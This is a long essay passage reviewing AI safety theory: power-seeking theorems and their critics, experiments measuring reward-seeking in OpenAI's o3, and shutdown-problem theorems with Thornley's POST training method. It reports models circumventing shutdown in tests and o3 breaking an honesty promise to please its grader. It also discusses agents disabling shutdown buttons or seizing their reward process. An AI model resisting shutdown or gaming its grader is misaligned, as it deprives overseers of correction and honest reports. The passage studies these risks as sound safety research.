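In 2017, well before that deadline, Open Philanthropy increased its support to $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, not far below the figure it had rejected. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, the money was conditional on MIRI raising the other half of its budget elsewhere.

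Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons. First, it had made several more grants in AI safety, so a large grant to MIRI would no longer look like such a strong endorsement. Second, a machine learning researcher had given logical induction a "very positive review". The machine learning community generally regarded this researcher, who was interested in AI safety, as outstanding, and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers agreed. Until then, Open Philanthropy had found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical research.

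The review was mainly evidence about the quality of MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy introduced the review by recalling how hard it had been to judge the work's technical quality, and an eminent researcher's opinion is good evidence on that. The balance of its advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the work's relevance. It said only that there was now a much more robust case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

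These positions are consistent. For MIRI's research to pay off, the agenda has to matter and MIRI has to make progress on it. If a funder thinks the agenda has a 10% chance of mattering, and a good review raises its estimate of MIRI's chance of making progress from 10% to 30% (these numbers are also invented), the chance of success triples from 1% to 3%. The funder can then reasonably give more money while still thinking that the agenda is probably irrelevant. A theorem can raise the estimate of progress without providing any evidence that the agenda matters.

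The proof was public, but outsiders can't find out whether the reviewer also commented on relevance. In 2018 a commenter on Cotton-Barratt's post asked Open Philanthropy how it had evaluated the 2017 grant. By the commenter's account, it replied that the decision rested largely on the reviewer's reasoning, and that it didn't have permission to share either the reasoning or the reviewer's name. The commenter argued that a panel of experts would have been more reliable than one person. Open Philanthropy had used something close to a panel in 2016, and had published many of the reviews.

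### How MIRI judged its own research

The larger grant was for general support, so MIRI did not have to spend it on more theorems like logical induction, and its priorities were already changing. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* says that MIRI began focusing on agent foundations in 2013, and that its main focus from 2017 to 2020 was a new, "engineering-heavy" set of research directions. MIRI's use of the money is therefore a poor test of whether the funder was right about agent foundations.

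MIRI kept most of the new research private. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares described the part he had been most excited about as an attempt to find practical foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on machine learning by gradient descent. He had hoped for something similar in 2016, when he suggested that basic research might change which kind of AI came first. Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He wasn't sure whether to blame the theory, the difficulty of the problem or MIRI's execution.

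MIRI was still pursuing agent foundations, although people sometimes read that verdict as being about that work. In the same update, MIRI named two pieces of theory as its most interesting public research of the year. One was Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and environment. The other was infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning by Kosoy and Alex Appel. MIRI also reported $4.38 million in support from Open Philanthropy in 2020, so disappointing progress had not deterred the funder.

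The failure matters indirectly for agent foundations because one answer to the advisers' doubts about deep learning was to help create a different kind of AI. By 2020, MIRI's leaders had lost most of their hope in their own attempt to do so.

MIRI itself later turned away from agent foundations, mainly because of how fast AI was advancing. When the Agent Foundations team left in June 2024, MIRI praised its "stellar work" but explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, the team's original sponsors, had grown increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results soon enough. MIRI had considered changing the team's focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, before deciding to part ways.

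A MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion in a comment on the organisation's 2025 fundraiser, went further, calling the team "a slam dunk at the time" and saying that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. If this is accurate, the theorems influenced how researchers think about agents, which is an achievement but does not in itself make AI systems safer.

MIRI's reason for stopping overlaps with the advisers' main doubt in 2016, although its leaders never said that the theorems were wrong or that the questions were bad. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, most of MIRI's researchers were polled in autumn 2023, and their median estimate was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. That would be 2032, within the 20 years that the advisers had in mind.

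## Power-seeking theorems and their author's later doubts

Another group of theorems is about how an ideal agent might misbehave, whereas logical induction is about how an ideal reasoner would think. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom had argued that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power, because staying switched on and acquiring resources help with almost any goal. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. Sceptics, including the machine learning researcher Yann LeCun, thought its proponents were merely projecting human instincts onto machines.

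In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to clarify the dispute with mathematics. The paper, which appeared at a leading machine learning conference in 2021, proves that in many Markov decision processes, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. Its first author, Alexander Turner, later came to think they had studied the wrong kind of agent.

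### Power as a range of options

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. By this definition, money gives a person power, and someone in handcuffs has very little power.

In a Markov decision process, a goal is a reward function R, which gives each state a number. Let V*(s) be the most reward that an agent starting in state s can expect to collect, if each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The power of the state is

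POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of (V*(s) − R(s)).

The formula subtracts the reward for s because the agent is already there and can't affect that reward. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Imagine an agent with two actions. One shuts it down for good. The other takes it into a hallway, from which it can move into a library or a garden and stay there forever. Shutdown, the library and the garden are worth 1, 2 and 3 points per step in some order, all six orders are equally likely, and the hallway is worth nothing. (It may seem odd to reward an agent for being off, but in this framework shutdown is a state like any other.)

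After shutdown the agent collects the same reward forever, so the power of shutdown is the average reward, 2. In the hallway the agent can pick the better of two rooms. Their rewards are equally likely to be 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3, so the better room is worth 2, 3 or 3. The power of the hallway is the average of these, 8/3.

### What "most" means

Power measures how well an agent could do on average. The reward function determines whether an optimal agent avoids shutdown, and this example has only six reward functions to check.

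| Shutdown | Library | Garden | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Hallway |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Hallway |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Hallway |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Hallway |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shutdown |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shutdown |

Shutdown is best in two cases and the hallway in four. In any row where shutdown is best, swapping the rewards for shutdown and the library gives the library the top reward, which makes the hallway best. The swap turns different rows into different rows, so in any such count the hallway must be best at least as often as shutdown.

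The theorems define "most" by counting, for any reward function, how many ways of shuffling its rewards among the states favour each action. An action is optimal for most reward functions if it wins or ties this count for every starting reward function. "Most" can therefore mean exactly half, although Turner and colleagues also give conditions under which the result is not always a tie.

Their first main result is about keeping options open. Suppose that swapping some pairs of states turns the futures available after one action into a subset of those available after another. Then, for most reward functions and every γ, the action with more futures leads to at least as much power and is at least as likely to be optimal. The proof also requires, roughly, that the agent can't reach these futures by some other route.

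Few environments have such exact symmetry. Another theorem applies to many more environments, but only to agents that maximize their long-run average reward. It compares sets of states, or of cycles of states, where an agent could stay forever. For most reward functions, an optimal policy ends up in the larger set. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so if there are other states where it could stay, most reward functions lead an optimal agent to avoid shutdown.

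Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. They keep the game's rules but let the reward function vary. If Pac-Man is about to meet a ghost on the left, going left ends the game, while going right keeps thousands of other lasting outcomes possible. Most reward functions therefore favour going right, though most look nothing like the game's usual score.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge limits to their results. The theorem about lasting outcomes predicts where an agent ends up but not how it gets there, so a robot may cross the middle of a room even if few reward functions would make it stop there. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. This can happen because power is an average, which a few very valuable outcomes can raise a lot.

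They acknowledged that they didn't yet understand when power-seeking harms anyone else, but still concluded that agents maximising average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They also conjectured that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

The swapping argument doesn't depend on optimality. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replaced optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing some parameter, such as the reward function, redirects it towards different outcomes.

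Let P(A | R) be the probability that the procedure chooses an outcome in the set A when the reward function is R. Suppose there is a swap of states, φ, that reverses every preference for A over B:

if P(A | R) > P(B | R), then P(A | φR) < P(B | φR).

Then among the shuffled versions of any reward function, at least as many favour B as favour A.

For example, a non-optimal agent might choose between shutdown, the library and the garden at random, with probabilities proportional to e^reward. It shuts down about 67% of the time if shutdown is worth 3 points, 24% if it is worth 2 and 9% if it is worth 1. So it is more likely than not to shut down in the same two cases out of six. Another non-optimal agent, one that tried to get as little reward as possible, would also shut down in two cases out of six, the ones where shutdown is worth 1.

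The tendency is stronger when more swaps are available. Shutdown can trade places with either the library or the garden, which gives the two-to-one ratio in the table. Turner and Tadepalli prove that in a small environment with three other states where an agent can stay, at least three-quarters of the shuffled versions of any reward function favour avoiding shutdown. The earlier paper had proved only "at least half". Turner and Tadepalli add that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

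A procedure that always shuts down, regardless of its reward function, is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Weak learners can also fail to be retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a video game that is hard to explore. If a learner never gets out of the first room, rewards beyond that room can't change its behaviour. More capable learners should be retargetable more often. Developers also want their training methods to be retargetable, since a method that produced the same behaviour whatever they rewarded would be useless.

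Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár took another step towards real systems in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assume the agent has learned one of them at random. They prove that in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on, the agent will probably avoid shutdown. Training doesn't determine how much the agent values states it has never met, so the swapping argument still works for those states.

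How much this shows depends on how far training narrows the agent's possible goals. If the agent in the example has learned nothing about shutdown, the library or the garden, it avoids shutdown in four cases out of six, as before. If training has taught it that shutdown is worth 3 points and that nothing is worth more, it shuts down every time. The proof also assumes that the agent has a goal at all, and that no goal compatible with its training is especially likely. These are strong assumptions about neural networks, and the proof can't justify them.

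### Turner's second thoughts

Turner has since turned against the earlier paper because he now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about trained systems, not because of any mistake in the proofs. His essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) explains much of his reasoning. In reinforcement learning, reward strengthens whatever behaviour led to it. The resulting system need not have reward as its goal, or have any concept of reward.

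Lauro Langosco and colleagues, for example, rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and the agent learned to run to the right. An optimal policy for that reward function would go wherever the coin was. A theorem about optimal policies would therefore have described an agent that training did not produce, just as the theorem about the three rooms did not describe the robot that had learned to go left.

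Turner and his coauthors noted in the paper that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, but they left the problem to future work and expected their main conclusions to carry over. Turner later called ignoring this objection a serious error. Readers can easily make the same error, since someone worried about very capable AI can take "optimal" to mean little more than "very good".

He still defends the retargetability paper as correct and relevant. It is certainly easier to defend, because it can apply to agents that don't pursue reward. An agent that has learned to run right doesn't pursue reward, but the process that trained it is retargetable if putting the coin on the left during training would have taught it to run left.

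However, even without the assumption of optimality, the conclusion is still a count of reward functions. Developers don't choose reward functions by shuffling numbers among states, so the probability of avoiding shutdown isn't two-thirds just because four of the six shuffles favour the hallway. Turner and colleagues had conceded in a footnote to the earlier paper that people might be more likely to specify some of the shuffled versions than others.

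### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad made this a central criticism in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He asks whether the theorems support the claim needed to justify worries about human extinction or disempowerment: that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He concentrates on the model of Turner and colleagues because most later power-seeking theorems build on it.

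Showing that power would be useful to an agent is far from showing that the agent will pursue it, let alone pursue it catastrophically. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of a person's goals, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the rule of law.

One objection is that the theorems address the wrong step. A tendency to resist shutdown helps explain why people couldn't just switch off an AI system that already wants to disempower them, but not why it would want to. Power in the theorems is only the ability to achieve one's own goals, and those goals might be to benefit humanity or save the whales. Thorstad also cites Dmitri Gallow, who argues that even an agent that likes to keep its options open might not want to disempower people, because it would then have fewer agents to interact with.

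This objection succeeds against anyone who treats the theorems as a proof of catastrophe. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that agents would accumulate resources, and gave little argument for it. The theorems still have a more modest use. A proof that capable AI systems would resist shutdown would matter even if few of them aimed to take over, because shutdown is people's main remedy for anything else that is wrong with a system.

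In one objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move between any two states in Dreamland but can never leave. Suppose Dreamland has *k* states, the library and the garden are the only alternatives, and all the rewards differ. The top reward is equally likely to fall on any of these *k* + 2 states, so going to Dreamland is optimal in *k*/(*k* + 2) of the shuffles. That is one-third when *k* is 1, as with ordinary shutdown, but 80% when *k* is 8 and 98% when *k* is 98.

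Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two bad choices. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then engineers can remove the danger by telling AI systems about Dreamland. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would notice that the sheep-counting states are all much the same and value them alike. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do and no longer shows that they would avoid ordinary shutdown.

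The engineering fix probably wouldn't work. An agent in the outside world could usually build a sheep-counting machine, so the outside world contains a copy of Dreamland and much more. The theorem would then favour staying outside. But this reply relies on counting states, which the second half of Thorstad's dilemma casts doubt on. The mathematics doesn't determine how to divide up the states, so a modeller could split ordinary shutdown into a thousand of them, one for each posture in which a robot can switch itself off, and get a different answer about the same robot.

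Thorstad also objects that we can learn little from shuffled rewards about how an agent will behave, or even how it might easily have behaved. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who would rather rob her. If the list also includes blackmail and murder, most shuffles make a crime the most valued option, but adding these options doesn't make the original person any more likely to commit one. People learn their values, and Thorstad expects the same of an AI system with a reasonable capacity for moral learning and reasonably good training.

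This is the most serious objection, because it applies to all three papers. Retargetability also leads only to a count, and Krakovna and Kramár assume that the agent has learned a compatible goal at random. The papers still support a weaker but useful conclusion, that being good at achieving goals doesn't by itself make an agent accept shutdown, so developers have to design or train it to do so. Theorems about an agent's preferences over a shutdown button address the design question more directly.

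Thorstad is fairly optimistic about the training. The paper describes asking OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asking whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows language models can recognise such a plan as wrong, but it is much weaker evidence about how a model would act if training had rewarded it for something else.

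### Tarsney's more favourable analysis

Another philosopher, Christian Tarsney, had been more favorable to instrumental convergence in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025). Using an abstract model of decision-making, Tarsney concludes that there is at least some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but that the idea may not help much with prediction. It is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. For example, if one door leads to a library or a garden and another to a workshop or a beach, neither gives more power in general.

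Prediction is easier when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. With that much power, the agent could bring about almost everything that its other options allow, so the option that leads to it ranks highest in power whatever the agent's goals are. This argument doesn't require counting states, so Dreamland is not a problem for it.

The bank robbery objection still applies, because an agent might care about how it gets power as well as what it could do afterwards, and refuse to take over for that reason. Tarsney's analysis is also least informative about weaker agents, which are the ones researchers can test before anything irreversible happens. But it gives a better reason for worry than the number of reward functions, and it suggests that harmless behaviour in a system with little chance of gaining power may be poor evidence of what the same system would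 do with a real chance.

### Do trained models pursue reward?

Turner's essay argued from how reinforcement learning works. By 2026, researchers could test a related question experimentally. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, studies whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. The paper cites Turner's point that a model can reliably earn reward without representing it, and doesn't count such a model as reward-seeking.

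Ordinary tests can't detect reward-seeking when the grader rewards what developers want, because a model that pursues either one behaves the same way. So Højmark and colleagues changed what the models believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If *F* is how often a copy uses the first style, the basic measure is

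*F*(grader prefers it, users don't) − *F*(users prefer it, grader doesn't).

A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. Both preferences have to change because a model that wanted to please users might assume that they liked whatever the grader liked. As a check, Højmark and colleagues tried the method on three test models trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right target each time.

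They then applied it to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more often, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents had described a grader that rewarded completing tasks, and 9% of the time when they had described one that rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

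This is close to a direct test of retargetability, although Højmark and colleagues don't describe it that way. They reverse which of two outcomes the model believes the grader prefers and check whether its behaviour changes to match. The gap in behaviour between the two beliefs was 78 percentage points for the late version and 16 for the early one, so training had made the model far easier to redirect. But the late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before the fine-tuning, so nearly all of the change came from the documents about a grader that valued honesty.

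Evidence from inside a model supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic researchers found a representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, and that steering the model against this representation changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is hard to explain if reward only strengthens habits and the model never uses information about its grader.

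These results are consistent with the claim that a trained agent *need not* pursue reward, and the agent that ran past the coin is still an example of one that didn't. But they undermine the more comforting idea that trained agents won't pursue reward in practice. A comment under the post *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* suggests a sensible middle position. The commenter doubted that o3 would take over its own reward mechanism if it could, and thought that solving the task was its goal only in certain kinds of coding work. On this view, the evidence counts against models being pure reward optimisers, but it supports the worry that reinforcement learning will make sufficiently capable systems pursue something like reward at least some of the time.

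Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly treats reward-seeking as one of several related motivations that training might favour, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. The experiments on o3 can't distinguish between some of these motivations. A model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake would get the same test results as one that wants approval only to avoid being changed by further training.

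The new evidence makes the theorem about optimal policies more relevant in one respect and less informative in another. If training produces models that pursue reward, optimal policies become a better guide to their behaviour, which partly weakens Turner's main reason for abandoning the theorem. But such a model's behaviour depends on what its own grader rewards, so a count over all possible reward functions becomes even less informative. For example, a model that keeps its promises when it believes the grader rewards honesty might also accept shutdown when it believes the grader rewards that.

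A system that wants reward may not want much power either. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes that a reward-seeker cares only about the reward for its current actions, so separate copies generally have no common goal, and modest concessions would satisfy many of them. It considers such systems easier to defend against than AI systems with long-term plans, but also more likely. It still expects an enormous risk of losing control once they become wildly superhuman. One possible reason, given by Højmark and colleagues, is that a reward-seeker might eventually try to seize the process that generates its reward. Control over that process would be useful whatever the grader had originally rewarded, so instrumental convergence would then apply again. Tarsney's analysis supports this reasoning better than a count of states does.

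The experiments support the view behind Thorstad's optimism, that models learn what to pursue instead of receiving it at random, but these models learned to pursue the grader's approval at the expense of honesty. The experiments also show why GPT-4o's answer about cancer is weak evidence. When Højmark and colleagues set up an explicit conflict between a user and a grader, one model reasoned in writing that it should choose the user because graders would reward that.

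Thorstad can cite *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026). They trained models at OpenAI on realistic scenarios that rewarded beneficial traits. Scores improved on dozens of tests of good behaviour, including in areas outside the training, and the improvement persisted when people tried to undermine it. These results are hard to reconcile with the assumption that a model's values in unfamiliar situations are a random draw. They are weaker evidence about what the models want, since a model that seeks reward could also do well on such tests.

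If values are not random, a theory of power-seeking needs to explain which values training favours. *Physics of RL*, a post with a toy mathematical model, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a training run has 10,000 episodes. If they are spread evenly over ten environments, a trick that works in only one has 1,000 chances to earn reward. With 1,000 environments, it has ten. Working out what the grader will reward can help in all 10,000 episodes either way. In the toy model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided that training is varied enough.

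Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general mathematical theory of which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several training methods and models. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking. The theory includes training, which Thorstad had criticised Turner and colleagues' model for leaving out. Researchers can therefore estimate how likely a trait is by measuring how its frequency changes, instead of treating every shuffled reward function as equally likely.

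In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the o3 result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Training did not make Olmo 3 more inclined to side with the grader. One replication on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it shows that this kind of training doesn't always produce reward-seeking. A theory like van der Weij's should be able to explain the difference, for instance by showing whether o3's training was more varied or simply longer.

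## Shutdown theorems: from an impossibility result to a training method

Whatever goals training gives an AI system, they are less dangerous if people can switch the system off. In the version of the problem that the philosopher Elliott Thornley uses, the task is to design an agent that

- shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button,
- doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
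- otherwise pursues its goals competently.

The last requirement makes this difficult. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero already meets the first two, because it doesn't know that people can turn it off and couldn't stop them anyway. A more capable agent might know about the button and be able to disable it.

### MIRI's attempt and an alternative

Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong posed the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They wanted a corrigible agent to shut down when its shutdown button is pressed, refrain from deceiving its programmers, tend to repair safety measures that break, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes. They proved that agents that maximise expected utility often have an incentive to cause or prevent a button press.

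For example, suppose an agent expects 10 points of utility if it keeps running and 2 if it shuts down. It gains 8 points by disabling the shutdown button. If its designers raise the value of shutdown to 12, it gains 2 points by pressing the button itself. To remove both incentives, the designers would have to make the two values exactly equal.

Armstrong proposed a correcting term that always restores the tie. Here it adds 8 points to shutdown, or 13 if the agent's prospects improve from 10 to 15. But Soares and colleagues found several remaining problems. One is that an agent that does equally well whether or not its button is pressed has no reason to keep the button working. It won't use resources to repair a broken button, and it will build a helper without a button if that takes slightly fewer resources.

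In 2016 and 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a different kind of agent, designed to do what people want but uncertain what that is. It therefore treats a request to shut down as evidence about what they want. Suppose a plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to people. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent first lets a person who knows the plan's value decide, the person allows the good plan and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 5 on average. Waiting for such a person is never worse than acting alone.

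Sven Neth objects that an agent might not value this information, or might not be certain to learn what people really want. The approach also requires an agent that already has the right ultimate aim, but people would most need a shutdown button for an agent with the wrong one.

### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proved three theorems that cover a wider class of agents than MIRI's. In the first, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent its pressing or try to cause it. Say that it puts the chance of a press at 50%, 10% and 90% respectively. The theorem applies to any agent that meets six conditions:

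- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, predicting what it will do next and judging its present actions accordingly.
- It doesn't mind tampering in itself. Two runs that differ only in whether it tried to tamper with the button are equally good.
- It doesn't care how probability is divided between equally good prospects.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
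- If it prefers X to Y, it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y.

Suppose the agent would rather the button stayed unpressed. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Because it thinks ahead, the agent sees its three actions as gambles between a run in which it shuts down and a run in which it continues. Its chance of continuing is 50% if it does nothing, 90% if it interferes to prevent a press and 10% if it interferes to cause one.
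2. Because it doesn't mind tampering in itself, continuing is equally good whichever action led to it, and so is shutting down. The gambles therefore differ only in their odds.
3. It prefers continuing, so it prefers the gamble with the best odds of continuing.
4. It reliably tries to prevent the press.

An agent that would rather shut down reliably tries to cause the press, for the same reasons.

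The second theorem suggests that useful agents will often care whether they are shut down. If they seldom did, the first theorem would pose little problem. The second theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or considers them exactly equally good.

Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can do a short run, in which someone presses the button early, or a long one. It is indifferent between the two when each yields 5 facts. A useful agent prefers 6 facts to 5 in runs of the same length, so if the long run improves to 6 facts, the agent must by transitivity prefer it to the short run with 5. By the first theorem, it then resists shutdown. If the short run had improved instead, the agent would have tried to get itself shut down.

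Ties are therefore easily broken. If each run can yield from 0 to 5 facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Thornley shows that the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of these pairs, so in at least 30 it has a preference about whether the button is pressed.

The third theorem deals with the reply that tampering takes time and effort. It assumes that the agent is at least minimally patient, meaning that it will sometimes accept less now for more later. Suppose an agent would rather find 5 facts today and 4 tomorrow than 6 and 2, and would rather find 6 and 2 than 7 and 0. Compare 6 facts today and 2 tomorrow with 6 facts today followed by shutdown. With complete preferences there are only three possibilities:

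- If the agent prefers to continue, it also prefers 5 and 4 to 6 and shutdown. It will give up a fact today to avoid shutdown tomorrow.
- If it prefers shutdown, it also prefers 6 and shutdown to 7 and 0. It will give up a fact today to bring shutdown about.
- If it is indifferent, both of these conclusions follow.

The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up. This is unfortunate, because patience generally makes agents more useful.

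### Which conditions could a safe agent break?

The conclusions aren't very surprising once the conditions are stated, but the theorems are valuable because they limit where a solution can be. Any agent guaranteed not to tamper with its shutdown button must violate at least one condition, so researchers can go through the list and ask which ones a useful agent could do without.

Most of the theorems' conditions are poor candidates for dropping. An agent that can't think one step ahead, or doesn't prefer better odds of getting what it wants, would hardly be useful. Thornley thinks an agent might manage without transitivity, but doesn't see how this would keep it shutdownable. Armstrong's correcting term makes an agent's preferences depend on the options available, but it has the problems MIRI found.

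Developers could also train agents to dislike tampering, which is the most natural idea. But "tampering" is complicated and could include threats, promises, copying oneself to another server and much else. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident that the dislike was broad and strong enough to hold in every likely situation. That leaves completeness, which Thornley was only beginning to explore when writing the paper.

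### Thorstad's objection about requests

Thorstad, who criticised the power-seeking theorems, thinks the first theorem leaves out the most important event, which is someone telling the agent to stop. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) gives the example of a dog that has picked up something disgusting. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running and still stop when asked.

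A shutdown request is a warning that something may be badly wrong, so the agent should raise its estimate of the harm it would do by continuing. An agent that respects people's wishes may also not regard obeying the request and defying it as equally good, which would violate the condition about tampering. Thorstad concludes that the theorem supports fears of catastrophe only if the agent is badly confused about morality and human preferences, or largely indifferent to them.

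This is a fair limit on what the theorem proves. But designers want a shutdown button partly because they can't be sure training has made an agent care about the right things. An agent indifferent to people's wishes could also disable the button before anyone had a reason to press it.

Tests on language models are equally hard to interpret. Thorstad recounts that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 circumvented the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models always complied when the instructions also explained how to do so. Much of the resistance may therefore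 have come from models trying to finish an assigned task under unclear instructions. That is reassuring about their motives, but misreading an instruction can still keep a model from shutting down.

### Dropping completeness

Thornley's proposed solution is an agent with no preference between runs of different lengths. It still prefers a long run with 6 facts to a long run with 5, but it doesn't rank either against a short run with 5. Thornley calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST.

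Decision theorists say that an agent has a preferential gap between two options when it prefers neither and a small improvement to one doesn't change that. An indifferent agent would prefer the improved option. People sometimes seem to have preferential gaps, since someone torn between two very different job offers is often still torn after one employer adds £100 to the salary. An agent with complete preferences has no such gaps.

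POST covers choices between definite runs, but real agents choose under uncertainty. In 2025 Thornley proved that POST and some further conditions imply a property called Neutrality. If two gambles allow the same run lengths, and one is at least as good as the other at every length and better at some length, a neutral agent always chooses the better one. The agent therefore never accepts worse results at each length just to change how long it is likely to run.

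For example, suppose a model is summarising a legal case and has a 65% chance of early shutdown. The summary will score 3 if the model shuts down early and 9 if it doesn't. The model could spend time writing a script that cuts the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but the lost time would lower the scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an ordinary maximiser would write it. A neutral agent wouldn't, because the script lowers the score whether or not early shutdown happens.

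A neutral agent can still resist shutdown when resisting uses no resources. Thornley argues that resistance always uses up something, such as time or computation, that the agent could have used for its task. This is plausible for most kinds of resistance, but it is an assumption about the world rather than part of the proof. An agent that satisfies POST can also build agents that don't, if that helps at every run length. Cullen and colleagues, who have tested the idea in experiments, concede this. They reply that the easiest agents to build are exact copies, which would be neutral too, and that a neutral agent wouldn't use resources to hide what it was doing.

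Thorstad also objects that POST makes agents less useful, and compares them to someone who reasons that they will be better off not having paid their taxes, whether or not they go to jail. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, a POST agent tries to do well at each run length but ignores the benefit of a longer run. If pressing a button would lengthen the run and let it collect a thousand more coins, it would still press the button only half the time.

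The loss is real, and the researchers accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one. But some loss is hard to avoid, since they are trying to prevent an agent that extends its own run whenever it benefits from doing so. The loss would be smaller if people decided how long the agent ran. Thornley also argues that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense, but the experiments haven't yet tested this.

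### A reward for varying the length

The training method follows from a behavioural definition of preference. An agent *prefers* X to Y if it reliably chooses X, and *lacks a preference* if it chooses between them at random. A POST agent should therefore pick a run length at random, then do as well as it can in a run of that length.

The reward function that encourages this is called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent faces the same situation many times in a row and can't tell which attempt it is on. On attempt *i* its reward is

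λ^(*n* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × (score ÷ best possible score for that length),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, *n* is how often the agent has already chosen this length, and *k* is the number of lengths available.

The division makes an excellent short run worth as much as an excellent long one. The other factor lowers the reward for a length that the agent has chosen too often. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short run on its first two attempts. On the third, a perfect short run earns 0.9 and a perfect long run earns about 1.11. The agent doesn't know what it did before, so it can't alternate, and its best policy is to choose each length with probability one half.

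### Experiments on small agents

*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley and colleagues, 2025) first used this reward to train simple agents that collect coins on a grid. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to neural networks and language models.

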